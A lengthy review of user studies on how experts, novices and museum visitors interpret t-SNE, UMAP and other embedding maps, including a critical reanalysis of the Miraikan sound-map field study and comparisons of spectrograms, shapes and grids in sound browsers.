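The default settings may also have put t-SNE at a disadvantage in Lakshika's experiment. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), four experts ranked unlabelled maps of the same data from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Default t-SNE maps had an average rank of 2.38, compared with 1.46 after a language model adjusted the settings. UMAP's defaults already averaged 1.54, and adjusting them didn't improve the rank. The experts judged visible qualities such as the separation of clusters, so a better rank doesn't prove that a map was more accurate.

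### How far the matching result carries over

A high rate of correct "same" answers can mean that people recognise the data or that they answer "same" too easily. The mismatched trials could distinguish the two, but Lakshika included them to keep participants honest and did not analyse them. This matters particularly for UMAP because the mismatched datasets also had three clusters, and a map with three neat groups might look like a match for the tour of any of them. If people also answered "same" more often for UMAP maps paired with the wrong tour, part of UMAP's advantage would disappear.

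The p-values also make the results look more certain than they are. The 1,905 judgments cover 18 datasets, five separations and five methods, or about four judgments per combination. The model includes a term for differences between people but none for differences between datasets beyond their measured separation. Its results therefore generalize better to other people judging these 18 datasets than to new datasets.

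Lakshika chose three clusters and four dimensions to keep the task manageable. A map of sounds starts from 128 numbers per sound and may contain dozens of groups, or none. Viewers also couldn't recognise anything in the artificial shapes, whereas a museum visitor can listen to two neighbouring sounds and decide whether they belong together.

The participants were fluent in English and had completed at least ten earlier studies on Prolific with a 98% approval rate. Lakshika did not exclude people with relevant training. At the end, Lakshika asked participants whether they used PCA, t-SNE or UMAP in their work, but did not report results separately for those who did. Most were probably laypeople, and if so, the experiment is useful evidence about the general public.

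Someone could answer every question correctly by matching shapes, without realising that nearby points stand for similar items, so the experiment does not test the first level of understanding. It tests whether viewers come away with the right number and arrangement of groups. The split cluster supports a prediction from the dot experiments, that people will assume a group on the map is a group in the data.

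### Finding groups, comparing distances and reading real items

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), Xia and colleagues used separate tasks to test how well people identified clusters, decided which points belonged to them, and compared distances and densities. To avoid penalising a method for bad settings, the researchers first asked 20 graduate students in computer science to choose the best of five maps for each method and dataset. They told the students the number of classes and the size of each.

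*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main study as finding that t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for identifying clusters, but less effective for comparing distances or densities. This agrees with what the two methods preserve. A good score for finding clusters is therefore weak evidence that the same person can read the gaps between them.

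Maps of recognisable items are closer to what the public would use. In the user study for *A Multi-Attribute Latent Space for Visual Analysis of Watches* (2026), novices and experts explored an interactive map of watches and completed tasks that included identifying types and comparing designs. Novices were 84% accurate and took 4.3 minutes per task on average, compared with 94% and 3.2 minutes for experts. Some novices were unsure at first how to tell clusters apart, but they became more accurate with practice. Novices also reported occasional confusion about what proximity meant.

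An accuracy of 84% is encouraging, but it measures how well people did with the whole system, not just the map. They could filter the collection and compare the watches by eye, so they could often answer correctly without relying on position. The confusion about proximity suggests that some of them did.

### Novices and experts choosing useful maps

Researchers who invent a projection method often print its map next to those of rival methods and let readers judge which is best. *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction* (Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa, 2012) tested whether people agree in such judgments.

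The novices were 31 undergraduates, 19 years old on average, who had no specific knowledge of projection methods. Fifteen read a description of each dataset and saw sample images, while the other 16 received no information about the data. The five experts, three graduate students and two faculty members, received the same information as the informed novices.

Each trial showed nine maps of one dataset, each made with a different method and drawn as white dots on black. Participants picked the two they found most useful and the one they found least useful, using their own criteria. The researchers told them that useful choices would make a second part of the experiment easier, although there was no second part. In a second experiment, all nine maps came from t-SNE, with one setting varied to change how clustered they were.

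Lewis and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of raters who gave a map the same rating, averaged over maps, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. Every rater marked two maps of nine as useful, one as least useful and left six unmarked, so chance agreement is $(2/9)^2 + (1/9)^2 + (6/9)^2$, or about 0.51. The experts' kappa of 0.39 in the first experiment then means that about 70% of pairs agreed.

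| Group | Nine methods | Nine t-SNE settings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Novices without information | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Novices with information | −0.40 | −0.26 |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that experts agree fairly well. Their other conclusion, that novices disagree more than they would if they rated at random, cannot be right. When 16 people choose among three ratings, many of them must choose the same one. For $n$ raters who all rate every map, the formula cannot give a value below $-1/(n-1)$, which is about −0.07 for groups of 15 or 16. The lower figures reported for novices must therefore come from some other calculation or from an error. They don't show that information about the data made novices agree less, and that effect reversed in the second experiment anyway.

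Other results still suggest a difference between the groups. In the first experiment, the maps that experts chose as useful tended to have higher trustworthiness, which measures whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original data. The correlation was .41 for experts, while for novices it was −.08 without information and −.09 with it. Informed novices preferred maps that filled more of the available space (a correlation of .44), apparently taking this as a sign of quality. The size of the gap between experts and novices is uncertain because there were only five experts, all from one university. In the second experiment, the experts' choices had no strong correlation with trustworthiness either.

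The novices did use what they had learned about the data. One dataset was the Swiss roll, a sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions. Novices who knew that the data change gradually along the sheet rated its clustered t-SNE map much more negatively than those who did not. Their judgment was sensible, since the clumps misrepresented a continuous sheet. But in the second experiment, both groups of novices tended to reject clustered maps whatever the dataset, whereas the experts' preference depended on the data.

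These undergraduates are among the few participants in this kind of research known to have had no training in projection methods. Their choices show that laypeople are poor judges of which map is accurate. However, judging accuracy is harder than reading a single map with an explanation, and nobody told the students what "useful" meant or what the distances represented.

### What makes a map attractive

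Thumbnails let viewers check a map against the items. Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023) used them in *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality*, a study with 54 participants and 11 image collections. Each trial showed eight maps of one collection, with every image drawn as a thumbnail. Participants distributed 15 points among the maps, up to four for each, or marked a map as bad.

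Disagreement was modest. In comparisons of two maps, an average of 18.5% of judgments went against the majority, where 50% would be an even split. The figure ranged from 11% for photographs of objects taken from different angles to 24% for photographs of Oxford buildings. In *DumbleDR* (2021), an earlier version of the study, the objects were rated easy to judge 83% of the time, and the Oxford buildings were rated hard 61% of the time.

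This looks like better agreement than Lewis and colleagues found among novices, but Morariu and colleagues recruited through their universities, and more than 85% of their participants were familiar with machine learning, visualization and projection methods. Only seven had no prior knowledge of projection, and Morariu and colleagues did not report separate results for them. The pictures may have helped too, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much.

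People preferred UMAP most often, followed by t-SNE, with PCA well behind, though some UMAP settings produced some of the least popular maps. To find out what drove these preferences, the researchers trained models to predict them from measures that describe only the visible pattern, such as how sparse the points are or how well the classes separate, and measures that compare the map with the original data.

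The best ranking model was right 70% of the time when predicting which of two maps a person would prefer, and 78% of the time for pairs on which at least 80% of participants agreed. Removing the measures of map accuracy lowered performance by only about two percentage points. Morariu and colleagues conclude that people pay more attention to how the points are arranged than to whether the arrangement is faithful. Some of the remaining visual measures may overlap with accuracy, so the small drop does not prove that people ignored accuracy.

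The participants' comments suggest that at least some of them looked at the content. One noted that a map of faces was "clustered by people, not emotions", and another that a map seemed to order the pictures by lightness. These participants had worked out what position on the map represented. Lightness was a plausible answer because the maps were made directly from pixel values. Similarity in an embedding from a trained model may be much harder to see.

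In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) studied how attractive or eye-catching maps can draw people away from faithful ones, an effect they call "visual interestingness". In their user study, this effect biased practitioners' choice of a projection for analysis. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look.

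Colour makes well-separated classes stand out. The novices in the 2012 study saw white dots without labels, so a clump had no visible meaning, which may also help explain why they did not share this preference for clusters. Nobody has tested this explanation by showing untrained viewers the same maps with and without colour.

The practitioners' bias also affects the public, because the designer of an exhibit or website chooses the map that visitors see. A designer who picks the map with the cleanest coloured groups may be choosing the kind on which visitors are most likely to mistake a group for a real category. Lewis and colleagues advise analysts to check trustworthiness before they rely on an interesting map. Designers could do the same before showing a map to people who cannot check it themselves.

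## A field study of museum visitors using a map of sounds

The most direct test of whether the general public can read an embedding map took place at Miraikan, the National Museum of Emerging Science and Innovation in Tokyo. Wataru Kawabe led the study, which took place in July 2022 according to Kawabe's website. For two days, visitors could enter a glass-walled room on an exhibition floor, record sounds, see where those sounds appeared on a t-SNE map of 5,000 others, and train a classifier to tell their sounds apart.

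Kawabe and colleagues wanted to know whether people would pick up the basics of machine learning by using it, with little instruction and no set task. The map was only one part of the study, so some of the results don't concern the map.

### How the event worked

At the entrance, a staff member used the system on a large screen to build a model that recognised bells, chimes and other small objects. During the demonstration, staff briefly introduced the map and explained that sounds with similar features appear closer together.

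Visitors who wanted to try it then sat down at one of five laptops. Most came with family or friends. One person in each party operated the system and answered the questions, and the others could join the discussion. Five parties making noises in one room would have spoiled each other's recordings, so the researchers replaced the microphone with a tablet on which visitors could find and play online videos. Visitors could record trains, monkeys and fireworks this way, but they also recorded whatever else was on the soundtrack.

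The map had several levels of zoom. The researchers used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, to sort the 5,000 sounds into 500 clusters. They then merged these into 100 clusters and finally into 20. Clicking on a cluster opened a window with its most typical categories and three sample sounds to play. At the closest zoom, each sound appeared as a small spectrogram, and clicking on it played the sound and showed its category names. Category names in the background showed visitors roughly what each area contained.

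This design gave visitors much more information than the bare dots of the laboratory experiments. It may also have encouraged them to see the clusters as real categories, because the background names made each area appear to have a subject. K-means would have returned 20 clusters even if the data had no natural groups.

Visitors could define categories first and then look for sounds to fill them, or record sounds first and decide on categories later. The classifier was a random forest of 15 decision trees that vote on the answer. It used the 128 numbers in each sound's embedding, not the map's coordinates.

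An optional worksheet had a printed copy of the map and instructions for visitors to mark where their recordings had landed and write down which sounds were nearby. On the second half, visitors could plan a classifier and mark where its categories lay on the map.

### What the researchers measured

The software logged what each party did. Afterwards, the representatives rated five statements about the system, including "You could understand what the feature map means." The researchers scored the ratings from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The representatives also answered three open questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were how the position of a recorded sound on the map is determined, what an AI model needs in order to learn sounds, and how to improve the model's performance. Eight parties also gave interviews.

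Representatives of 63 parties filled in the questionnaire. The researchers excluded two of them because the software had not saved their logs properly. The remaining 61 were 7 to 49 years old, with an average age of 17. Forty-one had never studied or developed anything related to AI, and 17 of the other 20 had studied it without developing anything.

The quiz table, however, adds up to 63 representatives, 42 without AI experience and 21 with it. The published percentages match this total, so the two excluded parties seem to have stayed in the quiz results. This hardly changes the findings, but the quiz figures below use 63 as the total.

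### Ratings and answers about the map

Visitors were fairly sure that they understood what the map meant, with a mean rating of 1.24, between "agree" and "strongly agree". They gave a mean rating of 1.25 for finding their own recordings on it, but only 0.86 for using the sounds already there to train a model.

On the open question, the researchers accepted 43 of the 63 representatives' answers (68%) and counted the other 20 as incorrect. Of the accepted answers, 30 referred to similarities between sounds and 13 named a particular property, such as frequency or loudness.

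It is doubtful whether the second kind of answer should count. Loudness may well affect the embedding, but it does not determine a sound's position. Someone who wrote "loudness" may have meant that sounds of similar loudness lie together, which is partly right, or that loud sounds are at the top, which is the misreading the question is meant to detect. If only the answers about similarity count, the share falls to 30 of 63, or 48%.

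The self-ratings are a poor substitute for the quiz as a measure of understanding. Visitors without AI experience rated their understanding of the map lower than visitors with AI experience (1.10 against 1.55), yet more of them answered the question about position correctly.

### Visitors with and without AI experience

Of the 42 representatives without AI experience, 31 gave an accepted answer about position, compared with 12 of the 21 with experience. The inexperienced visitors did better on all three questions, which Kawabe and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that prior knowledge sometimes misled people and that a fresh perspective may have advantages.

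A chi-squared test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. If experience made no difference, both groups should have the overall success rate of 43 in 63, so about 28.7 of the 42 and 14.3 of the 21 would be correct. The test compares these expected counts $E$ with the observed counts $O$, for correct and incorrect answers in both groups:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} = 0.19 + 0.41 + 0.38 + 0.82 \approx 1.8$$

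The usual threshold for significance is 3.84. A value of 1.8 or more would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The differences on the other two questions are even smaller.

| Question | No AI experience | AI experience | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model needs to learn sounds | 36 of 42 (86%) | 17 of 21 (81%) | 0.2 |
| How position is determined | 31 of 42 (74%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 1.8 |
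| How to improve performance | 32 of 42 (76%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 0.6 |

The agreement between the three questions adds little evidence, because the same people answered all of them. But the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the experienced group had given 10 correct answers instead of 12, the result for position would have been significant.

Under the stricter scoring, 24 of the 42 inexperienced representatives mentioned similarity, compared with 6 of the 21 experienced ones. Chi-squared rises to 4.6, above the significance threshold, but the evidence is weak because the scoring rule was chosen after the results were known. The experienced representatives also named particular properties more often (6 of 21, compared with 7 of 42). Perhaps they tried to work out a technical answer while the others repeated what the staff had told them.

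"AI experience" also describes only the person who filled in the form. One party, which built a model to detect trains at a railway crossing, included a family member with technical knowledge. A knowledgeable parent or friend may have influenced some of the 42 "inexperienced" answers.

The published confidence scores also contain an error. Mean confidence in the answer about position is given as 0.51 overall, but 0.70 for experienced visitors and 0.60 for the rest. An overall mean can't be lower than the means of both groups. If the inexperienced visitors' mean were about 0.42, it would fit the overall figure, and they would have been noticeably less confident than the experienced visitors, even though they got the answer right more often.

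### The most active map users scored lowest

If exploring a map teaches people how it works, those who use it most should understand it best. To find patterns of use, the researchers summarised each party's log in 14 numbers, such as the share of time spent on the map and the share of clicks used for recording. They then grouped the parties by these numbers with a clustering algorithm and settled on five patterns.

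| Pattern of use | Correct about position | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Much time on the map, many recordings | 42% | 0.25 |
| Much time on the map, few recordings | 56% | 0.39 |
| Little time on the map, mostly recording | 80% | 0.30 |
| Longest sessions, most clicks | 79% | 0.00 |
| No distinct tendency | 73% | 0.99 |

Visitors in the two patterns with the most attention to the map scored lowest. Those in the first row probably watched where their own recordings landed, and those in the second mostly browsed the sounds already there. Wrong answers in the first row included "no idea" and others too vague to count. Kawabe and colleagues conclude that understanding how sounds get their positions takes deeper insight than watching where they go.

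This conclusion rests on few people. A score of 42% is consistent with five correct answers out of 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 68%, barely reaching the overall average. The 56% can't be right as reported, because the researchers say ten people followed this pattern, and ten people can only produce multiples of 10%. The researchers did show that the five patterns differ in features such as time on the map, with very low p-values, but the algorithm had used those features to separate the patterns. They report no test of the differences in quiz scores.

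If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The map may have confused people. A visitor who had just heard that similar sounds lie together, and then saw a siren among musical instruments, had reason to doubt the rule. Visitors who hardly looked at the map saw no such exceptions and could repeat what they had heard. Alternatively, people who were already confused may have spent longer on the map trying to make sense of it. The logs don't distinguish between these explanations.

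It is less likely that the active map users had simply forgotten the demonstration. The visitors with the longest sessions had the most time to forget it, yet 79% of them answered correctly. They were also the least confident, and their mean rating for finding their own recordings on the map was −0.20, far below the others' ratings. Kawabe and colleagues suggest that the map may not have redrawn smoothly when visitors zoomed in and out.

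### Meaning in the axes and the origin

The quiz answers and interviews show some ways people misread the map. Some representatives with AI experience thought the axes had a meaning. They had reason to, because the interface displayed an x-axis and a y-axis, which were intended only to help visitors judge relative positions.

People who have studied data analysis have probably seen many scatter plots and perhaps PCA maps, in which the axes do mean something. This would explain why some experienced visitors made the mistake, though Kawabe and colleagues don't say how many. Leaving the axes out, as de Bodt and colleagues advise, would have removed the temptation to interpret them.

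Another group of visitors had recorded trains and ambulance sirens and was puzzled to find them apart on the map. The sirens were near musical instruments and the trains were near sounds of nature, although both come from vehicles. The visitors guessed that distance from the origin, the point where the axes cross, was important.

A sound's distance from the origin doesn't mean anything, since shifting the whole map would change that distance for every sound without changing the fit. But the guess was reasonable, because the map showed an origin. The visitors had seen that their idea of similarity didn't explain the positions, so they looked for another rule in what was on the screen.

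### Similar sources and similar sounds

The visitors described the map more accurately than they explained it. A siren has a clear pitch that rises and falls, much like a wind instrument, and a passing train makes a broad rushing noise somewhat like wind or water, so both positions make sense by sound alone. The visitors had expected the map to group sounds by what made them.

According to Kawabe and colleagues, several participants misinterpreted the map in this way, judging similarity by the meaning of the source instead of by acoustic properties. The letter-arranging experiment that Casasanto describes suggests that people would do this. The interface may also have encouraged it, because the names in the background showed what had made the sounds in each area, so it was natural to assume that the map sorted sounds by source.

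The map does partly reflect meaning, however, because VGGish learned its embeddings by predicting labels. Kawabe and colleagues name AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds, as its training data, while *Transfer Learning for the Efficient Detection of COVID-19 from Smartphone Audio Data* (2023) names YouTube-8M, a collection of 6.1 million videos. Either way, the training favoured similar embeddings for sounds with the same label, even if they sound rather different. Closeness on the map therefore reflects a mix of sounding alike and coming from the same kind of thing, and a visitor cannot tell which of the two explains a given pair of neighbours.

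A more accurate rule would be "sounds that the computer finds hard to tell apart are close together". The siren's position would then be less puzzling, because it is easier to accept that a computer might confuse a siren with a trumpet than that the two are "similar". Nobody has tested whether visitors understand this wording better.

### The visitors who suspected the echoes

One pair of friends came closer to a correct explanation. They wanted to build a model that distinguishes kinds of monkeys, and then recorded male and female human voices to see whether these would land near the monkey sounds. The human and monkey sounds ended up in "totally different places." After some thought, the friends suspected that the background noise in the videos was the reason. They said the sounds might have landed closer together if the monkeys and humans had been in the same room with the same echoes.

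Research on other audio models supports the idea that recording conditions affect a sound's embedding. *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) imitated the effects of different microphones and acoustic conditions on recordings of city sounds and measured how far the embeddings moved. The embeddings of the model YAMNet were less robust than those of OpenL3. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects* (2025) applied reverberation and three other effects to recordings at increasing strength. In the embeddings of OpenL3 and two other models, the sounds moved steadily along a particular direction as the effect grew stronger. Two recordings of the same voice, one in a tiled hall and one in a carpeted room, can therefore have noticeably different embeddings.

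Neither study tested VGGish, and nobody checked whether echoes had separated these recordings. The model may simply represent monkeys and people as different. The way the software adds new sounds could also have contributed to the separation, because two similar new recordings are placed near each other only if they also resemble the same reference sounds.

Still, the visitors reasoned in the right way. They made a prediction about the map, saw it fail, and proposed a cause that could be tested by recording both sounds in the same room. They were trying to reach the second level of understanding, which is knowing why two particular items are close or far apart, but the interface gave them little help. It played the sounds and showed their spectrograms, but did not indicate which part of a recording had determined its position.

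### Learning from the map or remembering the demonstration

Kawabe and colleagues conclude that participants generally gained a technical understanding of the system and of machine learning. They note that many answered the question about position correctly although nobody had explicitly suggested the answer during the event. But their own description of the demonstration contradicts this, since staff had said at the entrance that sounds with similar features lie closer together. Thirty representatives later gave more or less the same answer, which they may have worked out from the map or simply remembered. The worksheet also hinted at it by asking visitors to write down which sounds were near their own.

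The study also can't show that visitors gained anything, because it didn't test them beforehand. It had no comparison group that heard the same explanation but used a version without the map. If such a group had also reached 68%, the map would have contributed nothing to this result. The group might even have scored higher, given the low scores of the most active map users.

The 68% also applies to parties, not individuals, since companions could help with the answers. If 43% of individuals knew the answer and everyone visited in pairs, about 68% of pairs would include someone who knew it and could answer correctly. Real parties varied in size and not everyone helped, but the share of individual visitors who could explain the map was probably lower than 68%.

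Even after a staff member had stated the rule, 20 of 63 representatives could not explain it acceptably, and 33 did not mention similarity. Some were young children, and some may have missed that part of the demonstration. Designers should keep the rule on the screen next to the map, because stating it once at the entrance is not enough.

Kawabe and colleagues acknowledge that a written answer doesn't show whether someone can apply the knowledge, and propose more practical tests, such as having participants design a model on their own. A prediction task would suit the map better. Before and after the session, visitors could listen to three new sounds and guess which two the map will place closest together, which the software could check. Someone who had only memorised the staff's sentence would have trouble with pairs like the siren and the trumpet.

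Comparing versions with and without the map would require more people. Researchers would need about 116 parties for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 68% correct. At the 2022 event's rate of about 32 parties a day, recruiting enough for both versions would take a little over a week.

### Class boundaries on the map

The map showed where sounds lay but not how the visitors' own classifier separated them. Kawabe and colleagues propose drawing an approximate boundary line on the map so that visitors could see which side the model recognises as each class.

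*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes a similar display, in which users taught a classifier by choosing training examples on a two-dimensional map and the software drew the classifier's current boundaries over it. Users unfamiliar with machine learning found even the simplest algorithms challenging at first, and algorithms with curved boundaries needed many more examples before the teaching felt interactive.

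On the museum's map, a clean line between classes would also be wrong for some of the sounds near it, and perhaps for some far from it. The classifier separates sounds by their 128 numbers, and t-SNE reduces these to two coordinates without preserving any boundary, so the classifier can put neighbours on the map in different classes. Borders influenced judgments of similarity in the Santa Barbara experiments, so an inaccurate line could mislead visitors about which sounds are similar.

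It would be more accurate to run the visitor's classifier on all 5,000 sounds and colour each one by the result. The colours would then mix where the classes mix. Unlike a boundary line, this would also show that the classifier has to assign every sound to one of the visitor's classes. A model trained only on crossing bells and trains, for example, would label every dog bark as one or the other. Some visitors noticed this problem themselves. The party with the railway crossing added silence as a third class, and another party, which wanted a camera to photograph fireworks only when no cars or people were in the way, added other background noises.

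### Later work by the same group

A journal version of the study, *Technical Understanding from Interactive Machine Learning Experience*, came out in 2024. The group's next project, *TofuML* (Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025), had no map of sounds. It replaced the screen with a small wheeled cube and a paper mat with six areas, each for an action such as "turn left" or "shake". To teach the cube to turn left at a clap, a user puts it on the "turn left" area, presses the record button and claps a few times. The classifier is the same kind as in the earlier study. Each area's meaning is fixed and printed on the mat, so users don't have to read an embedding map.

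In a laboratory comparison, 19 people tried both the cube and a screen version with six buttons. On a scale from −2 (screen) to 2 (cube), they favoured the cube for enjoyment (1.26) and for learning about AI (0.79), and were almost neutral about ease of use (−0.11). The researchers then took the cube to Miraikan, where they collected data from 41 visitors aged 2 to 53. Twenty-four of them had never studied or developed AI.

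Some visitors again seemed unaware of what the model responds to. One assigned the spoken words "go" and "come back" to different actions, and another used hard and soft shaking of the same maracas. The researchers consider such pairs too similar acoustically and suggest visitors would have chosen better ones if they had understood how the model works. That isn't certain, because the visitor who used the two spoken commands was surprised at how well the model worked after just four recordings. But another visitor, who had tried to train it with maracas alone, reported poor results.

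These visitors might have noticed the problem if a map had shown their recordings on top of each other. Neither the cube nor the screen version had a map, and the researchers concede that the cube is more of a black box than a screen. They also say that they did not thoroughly examine what users understood, so the two museum events can't show whether a map helps people choose better training sounds.

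Sugano Lab has since moved further away from maps. Its 2026 research overview, *Visual Intelligence for People and Society*, presents a toy-like robot that learns to link movements to spoken words through a language model, and a game in which pairs of players look for the weaknesses of a model that matches images to descriptions. Neither gives people an embedding map to read.

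## Comparisons of what to show at each point on the map

At its closest zoom, the museum map showed every sound as a small spectrogram. A designer could instead use a photograph, a coloured shape or a plain dot, or arrange the points differently. These choices can help people recognise an item without playing it, find an item they want, or understand why an item is where it is. Most experiments measure recognition or search. The participants are often musicians, students or sound designers, and researchers rarely report how much the participants know about machine learning.

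### Spectrograms and photographs

People can take in dozens of photographs at a glance, but they have to play sounds one at a time. Nakao had worked on this problem before the museum study. *Investigating audio data visualization for interactive sound recognition* (Ishibashi, Nakao and Sugano, 2020) compared several ways of picturing sounds for users who search a large collection for examples to train their own sound recogniser. The pictures ranged from spectrograms to photographs retrieved by a neural network, and the paper assessed the advantages and disadvantages of each with a user study.

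Spectrograms and photographs, the two ends of this range, help in very different ways. A spectrogram comes directly from the sound and is close to what an extractor such as VGGish receives as input, so two similar spectrograms hint at why two points are neighbours. But recognising a dog bark in a spectrogram takes practice, while recognising a dog in a photograph does not.

Retrieval of this kind usually relies on a network that has learned from videos which sights and sounds go together. Given a bark, the software picks the photograph whose embedding best matches the sound, probably one of a dog. The photograph shows the predicted source of the sound, but not the echo, background noise or microphone quality, all of which may have influenced the sound's position on the map. Two barks recorded in different rooms could therefore get the same photograph but lie far apart. The photograph also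 adds details that are not in the sound, such as the dog's colour.

On the museum map, photographs would probably have strengthened visitors' expectation that sounds are grouped by source, so a picture of an ambulance among pictures of trumpets would have looked like a mistake. If the retrieval network also supplied the map's embeddings, neighbouring sounds would tend to get similar photographs, and the map would look orderly even where the embeddings were wrong.

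A small experiment suggests that people can learn to read unfamiliar pictures of sounds, and that some are easier to read than spectrograms. *AudioViewer* (2020) uses a network to turn speech into images. Nine participants saw one image at a time, chose which of four words it represented, and then saw the correct answer. The words, spoken by different people, included a pair that sound alike ("that" and "there") and a pair of similar length ("potatoes" and "shellfish"). Participants learned faster and ended with higher accuracy using the network's images than using mel spectrograms, which space pitches roughly as human hearing does. After 16 rounds, they identified 87% of the words from the network's images, while guessing would average 25%.

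This is good evidence about recognition, but the participants had repeated feedback on only four words. A museum visitor gets less practice and has more sounds to tell apart. People can also learn which picture means "shellfish" without knowing what the network responds to.

Images made by a network can suggest structure that isn't there. In *Audio Latent Space Cartography*, Jonason and Sturm (2022) covered a UMAP map of 60 instrument sounds with a continuous generated landscape. Their software estimates how well each place on the map matches a list of instrument names, blends text prompts accordingly, and passes the result to an image generator. With different prompts, the same map became a collection of mushrooms or Christmas ornaments. The landscape also fills the gaps between points, where there are no recorded sounds, and these areas look as solid as the rest. Jonason and Sturm demonstrated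 the method but did not test it on users.

### Shapes, colours and textures in a search task

The most detailed comparison of labels is Richan and Rouat's *A proposal and evaluation of new timbre visualisation methods* (2020). They studied sample browsers, which musicians use to look through large collections of short sounds. In each task, a participant had to find one of 30 sounds shown on a screen. Moving the cursor over an item played it, and pressing the space bar replayed the target.

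The sounds came from a set of about 800 notes made with virtual instruments, all at the same pitch, so they differed mainly in timbre. Richan and Rouat measured each note's strength at different frequencies, its roughness over time and its loudness over time, and used UMAP to turn these three profiles into positions on the map. The profiles were not embeddings from a trained model, but UMAP projects both in the same way. For comparison, Richan and Rouat placed the sounds at random in some tasks.

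The researchers tested three kinds of label against plain grey circles:

- The shape showed how loudness changed. Its outline started at the top with the beginning of the note and ended at the bottom, with a wider outline wherever the note was louder. A steady organ note would be round, while a plucked string would taper towards the bottom.
- The colour repeated the sound's position. The researchers laid a colour wheel over the complete UMAP map and gave each sound the colour at its location.
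- The texture came from a neural network. Richan and Rouat chose eight typical sounds and matched each with a black-and-white image, such as pebbles for a struck mallet note. The network blended these images for all the other sounds.

Fifteen people from the music and engineering faculties of the University of Sherbrooke did the tasks in a quiet room. All had at least two years of recent experience working with sound, and ten had at least ten years of musical experience.

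| Label | Sounds visited, similarity layout | Sounds visited, random layout | Seconds, similarity layout | Seconds, random layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey circles | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Shapes | 8.7 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Colours | 13.8 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Textures | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.6 | 15.7 |

The grey circles show what position contributes by itself. The similarity layout saved participants about three sounds per search (p = 0.04) but made no significant difference to the time. A simple calculation puts the saving in perspective. Someone who visits 30 sounds in an arbitrary order, without repeating any, is equally likely to find the target at any step, so the average number of visits is

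$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 30}{30} = 15.5$$

The participants needed 17.9 visits with the random layout, probably because the cursor sometimes crossed the same sound twice. With the similarity layout they needed 14.9, only slightly fewer than an orderly search that ignores position would need. The comparison is rough because the published means come from transformed data, but these experienced listeners evidently gained little from knowing that similar sounds were close together.

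The choice of sounds may partly explain this result. Each task showed 30 sounds drawn at random from about 800, so the displayed sound closest to the target would typically be about the 27th most similar of all 800. Searchers therefore had to rely on medium distances on the map, which UMAP preserves less well than close neighbourhoods. A map of all 800 sounds would have included closer neighbours and might have helped more.

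Shapes made a larger difference: participants visited about six fewer sounds with the similarity layout and five or six fewer with the random one. A participant who had heard the target fade quickly could skip every shape that did not taper. But searches were not significantly faster than with circles. Richan and Rouat suggest that participants spent the saved time looking at the shapes.

Colours and textures had no clear benefit. Some participants said the colours contradicted their own associations between colours and sounds. Textures slowed the search by about three seconds when the layout was random.

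After the tasks with shapes, participants gave lower questionnaire ratings for whether similar sounds were close together (p = 0.032) and for how helpful the placement was (p = 0.04), although the placement method was the same for all labels. Richan and Rouat conclude that people paid less attention to position when they had shapes to go by.

Another possible reason is that the shapes showed loudness over time, only one of the three profiles behind the layout. Two neighbours with similar frequencies but different loudness curves would have had visibly different shapes, so participants had some reason to doubt that similar sounds lay together. Either way, a label that helps people find an item can make them less aware of what position on the map means.

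The order of the tasks makes some of the other comparisons less certain. Participants always used each label with the similarity layout first and the random layout second. With shapes, the random layout took 14.3 seconds, compared with 12.7 seconds for random circles. People who had just learned to look near similar sounds may have kept doing so when it no longer worked. Part of the apparent benefit of the similarity layout with labels could therefore come from the switch to the random layout slowing people down.

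Richan and Rouat repeated the study online with 14 less experienced people, 13 of whom had between two and five years of musical experience. They also changed the colours to run from blue for dull sounds to red for bright ones. The similarity layout significantly affected only one measure, the distance the cursor travelled with texture labels, and shapes no longer helped noticeably. With the new colours, people visited five fewer sounds in the random layout but took 2.5 seconds longer to search in the similarity layout.

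Less experienced listeners may benefit less from a similarity layout. But the online participants also used their own computers and did fewer tasks, so experience is not the only possible explanation. The online group is probably the better guide of the two to how the general public, with no musical training, would respond.

### Lists, clouds and grids

Designers of sound browsers often justify a map by comparing it with a list. Sebastian Heise and colleagues introduced SoundTorch, a browser for environmental sounds, in 2008, and about a dozen users who compared it with a list preferred SoundTorch. It uses a self-organizing map, a method that fits a grid of cells to a collection so that neighbouring cells contain similar sounds.

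Frisson, Dupont and colleagues (2014), in *A Proximity Grid Optimization Method to Improve Audio Search for Sound Design*, point out two problems with the comparison. SoundTorch let people play nearby sounds instantly, so its advantage may have come from that feature instead of the layout. The list was also in random order. Sound designers normally name and tag their files carefully, so a list sorted by filename would have been a fairer baseline.

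In three experiments by Frisson and colleagues, people did worse with a "cloud", a scatter of sounds at their t-SNE positions, than with a competing layout. Of the designs tested, the cloud was the closest to a standard embedding map.

A grid sorted by filename was hard to beat partly because the collection contained many series with names like "Metal on the ground 1" and "Metal on the ground 2", so alphabetical order also put similar sounds side by side. A grid is also easy to search row by row without missing or repeating anything, while a cloud of points has no obvious route and its points may overlap.

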